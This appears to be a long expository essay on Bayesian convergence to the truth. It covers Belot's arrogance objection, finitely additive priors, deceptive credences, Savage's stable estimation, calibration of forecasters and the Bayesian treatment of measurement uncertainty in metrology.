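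Belot proves the same for every prior that is "open-minded" about the question. A prior is open-minded if, whatever string the person has seen, some continuations would raise their credence to at least 1/2 and others would lower it below 1/2. The result holds for being periodic, for being eventually constant, and for any other property that only countably many sequences have and that no finite string rules out.

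### The argument

We can now state Belot's argument in four steps:

1. For some questions, an open-minded prior fails to converge to the truth on a topologically typical set of sequences.
2. Coherence nevertheless requires a credence of 1 in converging to the truth.
3. When failure is typical, a reasonable person may have some doubt about succeeding.
4. Coherence therefore forbids a reasonable doubt.

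Belot shows that every method of answering these questions, Bayesian or not, fails on infinitely many sequences, and says in *Objectivity and Bias* that an approach can't be blamed for lacking a guarantee that no method has. The complaint is instead that a Bayesian who adopts a prior has to be certain that their method won't fail, while someone who uses a non-Bayesian method can admit that it might.

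Changing the prior doesn't help. Iris could give a credence of 1/1,000 to the sequence with 1s at positions 1, 4, 16 and so on, and she would then recognise it. But she would still fail on infinitely many other sequences, and she would be just as certain of success as before. She would be no more certain about an easy problem, such as finding a coin's chance of heads, so her confidence doesn't reflect how hard the problem is.

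### Which questions are affected?

Zaffora Blando examines how widely premise 1 (that failure is typical) holds, which depends on what finite data can show. The table assumes a prior that gives every finite string positive probability.

| Question | What finite data can do | Where the credence converges to the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a 1 among the first ten bits? | Settle it | On every sequence |
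| Will a 1 ever appear? | Prove "yes" but not "no" | At least on a typical set |
| Is the sequence eventually all zeros? | Neither prove nor refute it | Only on a meagre set, if the prior is open-minded |

Observers 1 and 2 illustrate the middle row. Their smooth priors give probability 0 to an endless run of tails, so they are certain that a head will appear and would stay certain after a million tails. They would be wrong only if the tails never ended. Estimating a quantity is also safe if the bits determine it more and more closely as they arrive, as the binary digits of a temperature do.

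Zaffora Blando proves that, once we allow more complex questions, every computable prior that gives all finite strings positive probability has some question on which it succeeds only on a meagre set. One such question is whether the sequence is Martin-Löf random with respect to that prior. A person with that prior is certain that it is, but the random sequences form a meagre set. The result holds whether or not the prior is open-minded in Belot's sense.

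Some Bayesians may want to reject premise 1 by forbidding open-minded priors. Belot finds this strange, and gives the example of Hyperion, a moon of Saturn. Suppose we record a sequence of bits, one each second, showing which of two points on Hyperion's surface is closer to the centre of Saturn. If Hyperion's motion is chaotic, the sequence will probably look periodic for long stretches, and if the motion is periodic, the pattern may be very complicated. It would be odd if rationality required us to believe that some finite record could settle for good whether the motion is periodic.

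Belot also describes a problem that affects every prior. Each day, a forecaster announces a probability of snow for the next day. We then check whether the average forecast matches the frequency of snow, separately for days with forecasts of at least 1/2 and days with lower forecasts. Every Bayesian forecaster is certain of passing this test in the long run, but fails it on a typical sequence. The responder in the game can force this failure with Putnam's trick, making it snow whenever the forecast is below 1/2 and keeping it dry otherwise.

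### Does typical failure justify doubt?

Premise 1 is a theorem, so it is more promising to challenge premise 3, that doubt is reasonable when failure is typical. Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, argues that most of the worry disappears when we consider learning from a large but finite number of observations. Iris is certain of reaching the truth only in an ideal limit. Before seeing any bits, she thinks the probability that her credence will be on the wrong side of 1/2 is about 1 in 1,400 after 20 bits and about 1 in 1.4 million after 40. This probability stays above 0 after any finite number of bits. In the limit she would have seen every bit, so Huttegger regards convergence there as a minimal requirement for learning from experience, not as a sign of immodesty.

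This makes her certainty look less outrageous, but Belot's objection has a finite version. Countable additivity also requires Iris to believe that her probability of being badly wrong shrinks towards 0 as the bits accumulate, so she is not allowed to believe that it will stay at 5% however long she watches. Pointing out that all data sets are finite doesn't help someone who wants to express that doubt.

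Another reply is that topology is a bad guide to what we should believe. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, discuss a 2018 paper by Jessi Cisewski and colleagues, who took Belot to be relying on a rule that nobody should give probability 1 to a meagre set. Cisewski and colleagues showed that such a rule has unacceptable consequences. For example, the responder in the game can add enough 0s to bring the frequency of 1s below 10%, then enough 1s to bring it above 90%, and do this again on every turn. The frequency therefore never settles in a topologically typical sequence, and the sequences in which it tends to 1/2 form a meagre set. But by the law of large numbers, anyone who treats a coin as fair must give that set probability 1, which the rule forbids.

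Belot suggested this example to Nielsen and Stewart. They argue that he needs only the weaker claim in premise 3, which permits doubt without requiring it. A person who is certain that the frequency will tend to 1/2 may be rational. Belot's complaint is that Bayesianism doesn't allow a rational person to be unsure of reaching the truth.

Even this weaker claim needs support, and topology provides less of it than the word "typical" suggests. In the game, a property is typical if an opponent can force it by replying to every move. That is a good reason for doubt when something may be working against us, but a moon of Saturn is not working against us. The topological standard also favours dogmatic priors. Someone who is certain that a fair coin generates the bits will always give "eventually all zeros" a credence of 0, and will be wrong only on a meagre set. Belot notes that making such a prior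 open-minded can turn a meagre set of failures into a typical one. Nielsen and Stewart are sympathetic to the objection, and say that a convincing version of the argument would have to explain when and why confidence should follow typicality.

I think the best case for premise 3 is about deliberate deception rather than topology. Iris may suspect that somebody is choosing the bits to mislead her. If she can say which sequences they might choose, she can include those in her prior. But she cannot express the suspicion that, whatever prior she ends up with, they will choose a sequence that misleads her, and that suspicion doesn't seem irrational.

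### Using a set of priors

The remaining replies give up part of premise 2, that coherence requires certainty of success. Weatherson (2015), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, accepts that Belot has a good argument against people with precise credences. He proposes imprecise credences instead, which represent a person's opinion by a set of priors rather than a single one.

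A set of priors can express doubt about convergence because one prior can give positive probability to another's failure to converge. Suppose Iris keeps her original prior but adds another that gives probability 1/10 to the sequence with 1s at positions 1, 4, 16 and so on, and otherwise agrees with the original. Each prior gives probability 1 to its own convergence to the truth, but the new one gives probability 1/10 to the original never settling. Iris's credence that both will converge is then the range from 0.9 to 1.

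A set of priors can, however, be too wide to learn from. Someone who held all the priors Beta(1,1), Beta(1,2), Beta(1,3) and so on would never reach a precise opinion about a coin. However many tosses they saw, some of those priors, once updated, would still give almost all their probability to the coin hardly ever landing heads. They would need a set wide enough to express their doubts but narrow enough to learn from, and they can't work out how wide that is from modesty alone.

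### Giving up countable additivity

Lévy's theorem also assumes countable additivity, which de Finetti declined to require. His best-known example is a lottery with one ticket for every whole number, which a person might reasonably consider fair. If each ticket has the same positive probability, the total is infinite. If each has probability 0, countable additivity makes the total 0. De Finetti allowed the person to give each ticket probability 0 and still be certain that one will win.

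Elga (2016), in *Bayesian Humility*, points out that Belot's argument does not work against Bayesians who follow de Finetti here. Suppose Jonas has a credence of 1/2 that every bit is 0, and 1/2 that there is exactly one 1, at a position drawn in de Finetti's lottery. Both hypotheses give probability 1 to any finite run of zeros at the start, so his credence stays at 1/2 however many zeros he sees. If every bit is 0, he will never find out, and he gives probability 1/2 to being in that situation. With a countably additive lottery, a later 1 would become less and less probable as he saw more zeros, and his credence would converge to the truth.

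Nielsen and Stewart show that this approach can satisfy much stronger demands for modesty. We can extend any coherent probabilities for finite strings to infinite sequences in a finitely additive way that gives probability 1 to every typical set. A person could therefore treat every finite string as if a fair coin had produced it, and yet be certain that the frequency of heads will never settle. They would still be almost certain that the frequency will be within 0.01 of 1/2 after a million tosses, and after any larger number we name. Their opinions about infinite sequences would then have little to do with their opinions about finite ones.

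Nielsen and Stewart compare Belot's argument to de Finetti's. In both cases countable additivity rules out an opinion that seems reasonable, so someone who finds either example convincing has a reason to drop the requirement. Someone who doesn't can answer that countable additivity is too useful to give up, or that sure-loss arguments with infinitely many bets support it.

### Certain of a falsehood

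Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2020), in *Deceptive Credences*, object that such modesty can be worse than arrogance. They call a sequence deceptive for a hypothesis if the person's credence tends to 1 although the hypothesis is false, or to 0 although it is true. Iris's swings are less serious by their standards, because she keeps returning to the truth.

An example shows how deception can have positive probability. Kira also wants to know whether the sequence is eventually all zeros. She has credence 1/2 that it isn't, in which case each bit independently has a 0.1 chance of being a 1. She gives the other 1/2 to the hypothesis that a fair coin produces the bits until a stopping time drawn in de Finetti's lottery, and that every later bit is 0. She gives probability 0 to the coin's stopping by any particular time, so on this hypothesis she forecasts every bit as a fair toss.

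Suppose the coin does stop, after 1,000 bits of which half are 1s. Kira's odds that the sequence is eventually all zeros are then about $10^{222}$ to 1. But each further zero is 1.8 times as probable under the rival hypothesis (0.9/0.5). After about 870 zeros in a row, her odds are even again. As the zeros continue, she becomes certain that the sequence is *not* eventually all zeros.

Before seeing any data, Kira knows that her credence will tend to 0 whichever hypothesis is true, and she gives a probability of 1/2 to being deceived. This makes her modest in Nielsen and Stewart's technical sense. Gong and colleagues reply that her modesty has no effect on what she does. Late in the sequence, she will make the same bets and decisions as someone who has learned the truth, and she cannot tell from her own state of mind whether she has learned it.

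Countably additive credences can be deceptive too, but only with probability 0. For example, Observer 1 is certain that the frequency of heads has a limit, and would stay certain even on a sequence where it has none. Gong and colleagues show that the modest credences in one of Nielsen and Stewart's constructions must also be deceptive for some hypotheses on some sequences. They argue that another construction makes it impossible to learn about unobserved quantities in familiar statistical models.

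Someone can give up countable additivity without having Kira's problem on a given question. Jonas may never learn whether a 1 will appear, but his credence stays at 1/2 and never approaches certainty in a falsehood. Nielsen and Stewart also claim only that modest credences are permissible. Still, Kira has a good reason not to keep updating by Bayes's theorem, because she knows what it will lead her to believe, whatever the truth is. Finite additivity allows for doubt about reaching the truth partly by making updating a less reliable way to learn.

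### Who can still learn?

Some people with merely finitely additive credences do converge to the truth, and in 2021 Michael Nielsen proposed a way to identify those who do so in a particularly strong sense. Almost-sure convergence lets each sequence take as long as it needs. Almost-uniform convergence adds a deadline. We must be able to set aside a group of sequences with as small a probability as we like, so that for any accuracy we then choose, some fixed number of observations is enough for all the remaining sequences. With countable additivity, almost-sure convergence guarantees this too. Nielsen claimed that without it, almost-uniform convergence holds if and only if the person's credences meet two conditions:

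- For every hypothesis, there is another that finitely many observations can settle, and the probability that the two differ in truth value is as small as we like.
- For every hypothesis and every threshold, the time at which the credence first exceeds the threshold has a countably additive distribution.

Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity*, prove that the two conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Their counterexample mixes a countably additive distribution with a lottery that picks the position of the only 1 in a sequence. The lottery gives each position probability 0, but for every power of 2, it has probability 1 of picking a position divisible by that power. Countable additivity would make this impossible, because no whole number above 0 is divisible by every power of 2.

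Consider the hypothesis that the sequence contains at least two 1s. When the person sees the first 1 at position $k$, their credence that another will follow is 1/2 if $k$ is odd, 1/3 if $k$ is divisible by 2 but not 4, 1/4 if it is divisible by 4 but not 8, and so on. If no other 1 follows, the hypothesis is false and their error equals that credence. For any required accuracy, the lottery is certain to pick a position where the error is small enough. But every group of positions that the lottery is certain to pick from includes infinitely many with the same error, so the errors don't tend to 0 across any such group, and no deadline works for every accuracy.

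The mistake in Nielsen's proof was to choose the exceptional sequences after the accuracy, when almost-uniform convergence requires choosing them before it. Countable additivity would repair the proof, because we could find an exceptional set for each of a series of ever finer accuracies and make their probabilities shrink fast enough that the combined set also has a small probability. Without countable additivity, the combined set may have a large probability even if each part has a tiny one.

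The credences in the counterexample still converge almost surely. Khan and colleagues also prove that uncountably many merely finitely additive distributions converge almost uniformly. Nielsen had said this too, but his proof of it fails for a different reason. So people who drop countable additivity can have Jonas's kind of doubt, but they don't have to. It is still not known whether Nielsen's two conditions always guarantee almost-sure convergence, or what further condition would make his characterization correct.

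### Certainty from the inside

Bayesians who keep countable additivity can accept premise 2 and deny that the certainty is a fault. Skyrms made this point when he replied to the sceptic that people already believe the real sequence lies outside the failure set. Iris's certainty follows from her opinions about sequences, so she couldn't give it up without changing those opinions or becoming incoherent.

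Belot considers a related defence, which treats the sequences in the failure set as sceptical fantasies, like the idea that we are brains in vats. He rejects the comparison because Iris sees every bit correctly, and the bits eventually rule out every false sequence.

Lévy's theorem also rules out less scepticism about learning from experience than it seems to, since a sceptic about prediction can accept all of it. Suppose someone thinks that past bits are no guide to future ones, and so gives every string of $n$ bits a probability of $1/2^n$. This person is coherent and countably additive, so they must be certain that their credences will converge to the truth about any hypothesis concerning the sequence. They expect this because they will see the bits as they arrive. After a million zeros in a row, they will still give the next bit an even chance of being a 1.

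Skyrms's defence is also of little use to someone with a different prior. Suppose Leo thinks there is a 1/10 probability that a prankster placed the 1s at positions 1, 4, 16 and so on. He must then think there is at least a 1/10 probability that Iris will never settle. Her proof that she will succeed gives him no reason to change his mind, because it relies on her prior.

The proof carries over to anyone whose distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to Iris's, since they also give her failure set probability 0. Anyone else gives positive probability to some event that Iris gives probability 0, and must allow that she may be wrong about it forever.

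## Whether eventual agreement makes a posterior a measurement

Iris's certainty that she will reach the truth gives Leo no reason to trust her. If they saw the same data and ended up with the same credences, that might be a better reason. Savage, Bartlett and colleagues (1962), in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*, reproduce a 1959 lecture in which Savage says that such objectivity as we have in practice comes from the way different opinions converge under the weight of evidence. According to Bandyopadhyay and Brittan, Bayesians who regard priors as personal typically take this view. It amounts to a short argument:

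1. A result is objective if people with different starting opinions agree on it.
2. People who see the same data and rule out the same things come to agree.
3. Their posteriors therefore become objective.

Step 2 is roughly the Blackwell-Dubins theorem. If the argument works, posteriors have at least one of the four marks of a measurement, namely that different instruments agree.

The statistician R. A. Fisher wrote that if the prior stops mattering in large samples, it should be possible to draw valid conclusions from the data alone. Savage thought this was a mistake because the convergence is not uniform, so more than a small range of opinions remains open however strong the evidence is.

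### Any posterior from some prior

Suppose the data favour a hypothesis over its rival by a likelihood ratio $L$, and we want somebody to end up with a posterior of $q$. We only need to give them prior odds of

$$\frac{1}{L}\times\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

If $L$ is 1,000, someone with prior odds of 1 to 1,000 ends with a posterior of 0.5, someone with odds of 1 to 99,000 ends with 0.01, and someone with odds of about 1 to 10 ends with 0.99. None of them is dogmatic, since each gives both hypotheses a positive probability. The 600 tosses with 386 heads favour a chance of 0.65 over 0.5 by about 68 billion to 1, so someone who started at odds of 1 to 68 billion would be undecided after seeing them.

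We can do the same with a smooth prior. A person who starts with Beta(1,3269) will forecast heads with probability 387/3,870, or 0.1, after those 600 tosses. This prior rules out nothing that observers 1 and 2 take seriously, so all three people expect to agree in the end. But if 65% of the tosses land heads, the third person needs about 209,000 tosses to get within 0.01 of that figure, and for any number of tosses we could choose a similar prior that needs more.

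The philosopher Clark Glymour objected in 1980 that convergence theorems show only that rational Bayesians are certain of reaching the truth, which may reassure Bayesians but shouldn't persuade anyone else to become one. Part of John Earman's objection, in 1992, was that scientists often agree after a modest amount of evidence, and a theorem about the limit doesn't explain how.

A subjectivist can reply that nobody holds the prior Beta(1,3269) about an ordinary coin. That is probably true, but such a prior is still coherent. The reply depends on what opinions people actually hold, so the subjectivist has to describe which opinions are harmless.

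### Weighing a potato

Savage gave one in the same lecture. You are holding a potato and have only a vague idea of its weight. You would struggle to draw your prior as a curve, but you can answer questions about it. If you learned that the weight was either 146 or 147 grams, to the nearest gram, you would probably accept nearly even odds on each. From answers like this, Savage supposes that your prior density has two properties:

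- Between 100 and 300 grams, it varies by at most a few per cent within any range of 10 grams.
- It is nowhere enormously higher, say 1,000 times higher, than its lowest value between 100 and 300 grams.

You then put the potato on a balance whose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 gram, and it reads 174.3 grams. Savage concludes that your posterior is very nearly a bell curve centred on that reading with the same standard deviation, whatever the rest of your prior looks like.

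We can bound the error in this approximation. Less than a millionth of a bell curve lies more than five standard deviations from its centre, so even a prior 1,000 times as high beyond that would leave less than 0.1% of the posterior outside 169.3 to 179.3 grams. Within that range, if "a few per cent" means 5%, the slope of the prior can change the probability of any set of weights by little more than 0.01. After a single reading, two people who meet both conditions can therefore differ by at most about 0.03 in the probability they give to any claim about the weight.

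Savage called this "precise measurement". In 1963, he and the psychologists Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman developed it as "stable estimation". It answers Earman much better than the limit theorems do, because it applies to a known amount of data and people can check its conditions in advance.

The conditions can fail in ordinary situations. Savage imagines that you weighed a potato yesterday and think today's potato may be the same one. Suppose yesterday's reading on the same balance was 170.0 grams, and you are 99% sure that the potatoes are the same. Today's reading of 174.3 is surprising, but you should still be about 98% sure, and if they are the same, your estimate of the weight is 172.15 grams. The prior has moved the estimate away from today's reading by more than twice the balance's standard deviation. That seems right, since yesterday's reading was evidence too.

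Observers 1 and 2 fail the conditions even after 600 tosses. Observer 1's prior density is nearly five times as high at a chance of 0.60 as at 0.68, and both values are within about two standard deviations of the observed frequency. After about 600,000 tosses, that range would be narrow enough for the density to vary by only 5% across it.

Some questions never satisfy the conditions for stable estimation. Savage mentions finding an upper limit on a danger from a perfect safety record. Suppose a new vehicle makes 1,000 trips without an accident. With a flat prior, the probability of an accident on the next trip is about 1 in 1,000, but with Jeffreys's prior it is about 1 in 2,000. The two priors differ most near a chance of 0, which is where the likelihood is highest. Savage thought we could still get useful limits in such cases, but called any theory with unjustified exactness "a false servant".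 Stable estimation also doesn't help with a choice between two particular theories, such as Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, because there is no range of neighbouring values over which a prior could be nearly flat.

Jeffreys would have reached the same result for the potato with an exactly constant prior. Savage objected that a constant prior represents nobody's opinion and that Jeffreys was presenting a valuable approximation as an exact conclusion. In Savage's version, the agreement depends on facts about the people as well as the potato. Kadane and Chuang, in *Stable Decision Problems*, quote de Finetti's advice to find out what happens when we change the initial opinion within "a reasonable neighborhood", since any opinion is only vaguely acceptable. They consider stability under such changes the beginning of a Bayesian theory of robustness, though someone still has to decide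 which neighbourhood is reasonable.

### Agreement without truth

People may agree quickly and still be wrong. Suppose everyone shares Hana's belief that a coin's chance of heads is either 0.30 or 0.75, but the true chance is 0.65. Repeated tosses will soon lead them to agree on 0.75. That answer is wrong, but it would count as objective under step 1 of the argument.

The theorems compare people who differ only in their priors, so they assume that everyone shares the same likelihoods. Savage says that we might cautiously call likelihoods objective, but that they are really expressions of opinion. Suppose everyone accepts that 15 readings follow a bell curve. If the largest reading is as far from the second largest as the second largest is from the smallest, they will start talking about a faulty reading, which shows that they doubted the bell curve all along.

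When Bayesians with different priors use the same likelihoods, their eventual agreement shows that the differences between their priors no longer matter, but not that the likelihoods are correct. They are in some ways like people reading the same balance, who would all miss its faults. To test the likelihoods, they would need other data or a different kind of experiment.

### Calibrating the forecaster

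We could instead check posteriors as we check instruments, by comparing a series of readings with what happened. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days they give a 30% probability of rain, and similarly for other percentages. This check doesn't require a "true" probability of rain for each day. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* cites a 1977 study by Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler, which found that experienced weather forecasters were, on the whole, well calibrated.

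Calibration alone is not enough. If it rains on 30% of days in some town, a person who forecasts 30% every day will be perfectly calibrated, but their forecast, like a thermometer stuck at the average temperature, won't show which days are more likely to be wet.

A stricter test examines particular groups of days. We may choose the days by any rule, as long as we decide whether to include each day before we know its weather. We return to the machine that repeats its last result with probability 0.9, and the observer who treats its results as independent tosses.

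| Tosses in the test | Average forecast of heads | Frequency of heads |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Those that follow a head | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Those that follow a tail | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The overall record looks excellent, and the other two rows expose the false model.

Dawid proved in 1982 that coherent forecasters must expect to pass all such tests. Let $p_k$ be the frequency of rain on the chosen days up to day $k$, and $f_k$ the average forecast for those days. If the forecaster learns each day's weather before making the next forecast, and the number of chosen days grows without limit, then

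$$p_k-f_k\to0$$

with probability 1 under the forecaster's own distribution.

We can understand the proof through bets. On the $i$-th chosen day, a bettor buys $1/i$ of a ticket that pays one dollar if it rains, at a price set by the forecast. Every purchase is fair by the forecaster's own probabilities. Its gain has a variance of at most $1/(4i^2)$, and these variances add up to no more than $\pi^2/24$, or about 0.41. The bettor's total gain is therefore a martingale with bounded variance, so by the forecaster's probabilities it converges to a finite limit with probability 1. If it kept raining 10 percentage points more often than forecast, the total gain would instead grow without limit, like $0.1\times(1+\frac12+\frac13+\cdots)$. The forecaster must therefore give probability 0 to that kind of failure.

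Dawid considered this bad news for coherence, although it sounds reassuring. Suppose that each evening a forecaster announces a temperature and gives the next day's maximum an equal chance of being above or below it. After 100 days, the maximum has been above the announced temperature 80 times. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the chance of 80 or more such days was about 1 in 1.8 billion. Most of us would conclude that the forecasts were too low and add a few degrees to the next one. But the forecaster already knew this record when they chose the next temperature, so they must still give a probability of exactly 1/2 to the maximum being above it. If they now correct that temperature, they are giving two different probabilities to the same event on the same information.

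Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, and sensible ones know that they might be. Yet a coherent forecaster assigns probability 0 to being miscalibrated in the long run, which conflicts with the spirit of Cromwell's rule. Belot makes a similar complaint about Bayesian arrogance. Dawid recommends treating our own probabilities like the output of a computer program, which we use while it works and replace when its record is bad. He admits that this is incoherent and that nothing guarantees it will work better.

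Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's article, accepts the theorem but not the conclusion Dawid draws from it. To have the distribution that the theorem assumes, a forecaster would have to remember everything, anticipate everything they might ever learn, including new meteorological theories, and decide in advance how to respond to each discovery. Nobody can do this. A forecaster who could would already have decided how to respond to a bad record, so seeing one would give them no reason to change their mind. Kadane adds that no finite record can contradict a statement about a limit.

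Kadane is right that real people have no such distribution, but this also weakens the claim that their forecasts follow from one. The point about limits is less convincing, because the finite record of 80 days in 100 is already strong evidence against the forecaster for anyone who gives even a small prior probability to bias in the forecasts.

Feedback is essential to the theorem. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, note that coherent people who don't learn the earlier outcomes may not expect to be calibrated. Suppose a box contains 1,000 light bulbs from the same batch, and you think it equally likely that they all work or that none do. If nobody tells you any results, you will give each bulb a probability of 1/2 of working, although you are certain that the frequency of working bulbs will be 0 or 1. With feedback, you learn from the first bulb whether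 the rest work, and all your later forecasts are right.

At the end of the article, Dawid wonders whether a coherent distribution could incorporate its own record so well that it could never be miscalibrated. Oakes (1985) proved that no such distribution exists. Putnam's trick shows why, since it can produce a sequence to defeat any method that gives definite probabilities. So no choice of prior can guarantee a good record, though a good record is still a reason to trust a forecaster.

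### An expert who wants to pass

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a person who knows nothing about the weather can pass a calibration test, whatever the weather, by choosing their forecasts partly at random. Putnam's trick fails against such a forecaster because nobody can arrange the weather to contradict a forecast that the forecaster has not yet drawn.

*Merging and testing opinions* examines whether a better test could catch such a person. Bob claims to be an expert on an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, and must state a full probability distribution for it before it starts. Alice announces beforehand which finite records would make her reject each distribution. She wants a test that an honest, informed expert will pass with, say, at least 95% probability. Bob can manipulate the test if drawing his distribution at random from some finite list makes him likely to pass on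 every possible sequence.

If Bob may state any of the probability distributions that Savage's axioms allow, including those that are not countably additive, he can manipulate every such test. The proof sets up a game between Bob and nature. If Bob knew nature's distribution, he could state it (or one that does equally well) and pass with a probability of at least 95%. A minimax theorem shows that a single random strategy lets him do almost as well even if he knows nothing about nature's choice.

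The result is different if Bob may only state distributions with the Blackwell-Dubins property, meaning that their forecasts merge with those of every distribution absolutely continuous with respect to them. All countably additive distributions have this property. Alice can then use a simple test. She picks one sequence, such as all heads, and rejects Bob if the data begin with a run of heads to which he gave a probability below 5%. An expert who states that the coin is fair fails after five heads in a row, one with observer 1's prior after two, and one with observer 2's prior after 153. Since Bob's list is finite, a long enough run of heads would make him fail whichever distribution he had drawn.

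If we restrict experts to opinions on which data can produce consensus, data can also expose someone pretending to be an expert. In practice, though, the test is very weak. It catches Bob only if the sequence begins with a long run of heads, and there is no upper limit on the length of the run that Alice needs. For countably additive distributions, there are stronger tests that an uninformed person fails on all but a meagre set of sequences. *Merging and testing opinions* proves that no test can do this for every distribution with the Blackwell-Dubins property.

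The link between testing and merging largely disappears when the forecaster has no motive to cheat. Alice can test any honestly stated distribution by waiting for an event to which it assigns a low probability, whether or not its forecasts would merge with anyone else's.

### Which changes of mind are Bayesian?

Suppose we can see people's credences but not the reasoning behind them. A thousand people all have a credence of 1/2 that a company is sound. Each receives private news, and the next day they all have a credence of 0.9. They could all have updated by Bayes's theorem, even though a Bayesian doesn't expect their own credence to rise on average.

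*The Empirical Content of Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2021) shows that everyone's credence can rise together even when each person updates correctly. For example, each person may start with a credence of 1/2 that a company is sound, and expect good news with probability 0.9 if it is sound and 0.1 if it is not, and bad news otherwise. Good news then raises each person's credence to 0.9. They all receive good news, perhaps because the company sends nothing else. In that case they are wrong about how the news arises, but they have still applied Bayes' rule correctly to their own assumptions.

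The general result concerns people who share a prior $\mu_0$ and receive independent news from the same source. Let $\bar\mu_1$ be the average of their posteriors. Their credences are compatible with Bayesian updating if and only if there is some fixed number $c$ such that

$$\bar\mu_1(E)\le c\,\mu_0(E)\quad\text{for every event }E.$$

This is a stronger form of absolute continuity. If there are finitely many possibilities and the prior gives each a positive probability, some $c$ always works, so every pattern of posteriors is compatible with Bayesian updating. The only detectable mistake would be raising a credence from 0. With infinitely many possibilities, the condition rules out a little more. If people began with observer 2's prior for a coin and their posteriors averaged to a flat curve, no $c$ would work, because observer 2's prior density falls to 0 as the chance of heads approaches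 0.

Molavi assumes that the person checking sees everyone's credences exactly and can observe an unlimited number of people, which makes the task as easy as possible. Stricter tests need further assumptions. For example, if people know the true distribution of the news, their average posterior must equal their prior.

Bayesian updating therefore does little to guarantee that a posterior is a measurement. The thousand people agree with one another and have broken no rule, but they would have reached 0.9 whether or not the company was sound. We can discover this only by investigating where the news came from.

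### Degrees of belief in the laboratory

Measurement scientists have also argued about these questions. *The Evaluation of Measurement Uncertainties and its Epistemological Ramifications* (de Courtenay and Grégis, 2017) traces their argument to errors that stay the same when a measurement is repeated. Suppose a laboratory measures the length of a metal block by comparing it with a standard block several times and adding the average difference to the standard's length. The differences vary, so the laboratory can use statistics to estimate the uncertainty of their average. The standard's length is also uncertain, but any error in it affects every result equally, so repeating the comparison reveals nothing about it. The laboratory has only a certificate stating that the standard's length is within certain limits.

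On the frequency view of probability, the constant error has no distribution, so the laboratory would have to report two separate uncertainties. The international guide to measurement uncertainty, first published in 1993, tells it to use a degree of belief instead. If the certificate says that the standard is within 60 nanometres of its stated length, the laboratory treats every value in that range as equally probable. This gives a standard deviation of $60/\sqrt3$, or 35 nanometres. If the scatter contributes 40 nanometres, the combined uncertainty is

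$$\sqrt{40^2+35^2}\approx53\text{ nanometres}.$$

Critics complained that this adds a fact about an apparatus to a person's state of mind. One way to remove the inconsistency was to treat both parts as degrees of belief, and a 2008 supplement moved in that direction. Laboratories would start with prior distributions for all the quantities, update them where they had readings, and calculate a distribution for the result. De Courtenay and Grégis call the wider change of attitude an "epistemic turn". In the official vocabulary, an "uncertainty approach", in which people assign reasonable values based on the available information, began to replace an "error approach", in which they try to get as close as possible to a true value.

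Savage's lecture contains a good argument for the Bayesian side. If a balance's error is equally likely to be anything between −0.5 and 0.5 grams, and we weigh an object twice and report the average ± 0.39 grams, our interval will contain the true weight 95% of the time. If the readings are 20.0 and 20.9, the true weight must lie between 20.4 and 20.5, so the interval is certain to contain it. But if both readings are 20.0, the weight could be anywhere from 19.5 to 20.5, and with a nearly flat prior the probability that the interval contains it is only 78%. The posterior therefore measures how much to trust the readings we have, which the method's overall success rate of 95% does not.

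But Bayesian margins of error can also be badly wrong. Suppose the strength of a signal is the sum of the squares of 100 voltages. A laboratory measures each voltage once, with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and gives each a flat prior. If every voltage is really 1, the true strength is 100. The squares of the readings add up to about 200, because random errors increase the average square. The posterior mean is about 100 higher still, because it adds the variance of each voltage. The laboratory will report roughly 300 ± 32, and its 95% intervals will almost never contain the true strength. A flat prior on each voltage implies a steep prior on the strength, whose density is multiplied by $2^{49}$ when the strength doubles.

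Robin Willink, a critic of the Bayesian revision, thinks subjective probability suits a person's own decisions but can produce unacceptable results when a laboratory measures something for a client. Willink also argues that the "objective" alternative, in which a distribution accurately represents a body of information, leads to a contradiction. Willink distinguishes personal doubt about a constant from the randomness of a physical process, and thinks we can't always combine them as if they were the same thing. The signal example supports at least the practical worry, since a client who buys many such measurements would find the stated margins useless.

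de Courtenay and Grégis object to a different part of the change. Some metrologists want to stop talking about true values and errors because we would need to know the true value already in order to calculate the error. They reply that the equation "reading = true value + error" is an instruction more than a description. It tells people to look for whatever has disturbed the reading and correct it, for example by allowing for the expansion of a warm metal block. Accuracy then depends on how reliable this process of correction is, and it involves a whole community of laboratories with a common target. A Bayesian can answer, as one of their reviewers did, that a credence about the length of a block is still about the block. That is fair, but we still need the idea of error to explain why two laboratories with different results should look for a fault, when each has correctly expressed its own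 state of knowledge.

The revision of the guide has been slow. A new introduction appeared in 2023, but it did not replace the 2008 main text, which still combines the two kinds of probability. Metrologists continue to disagree about which should be the foundation.

In the meantime, laboratories can correct many of the degrees of belief they use. The 60 nanometres on the certificate may have been partly judgement, but another laboratory can compare the standard block with a better one and find that the standard block is 200 nanometres too long. But nobody has a better standard for checking a prior of 1/10 for a new theory of gravity.
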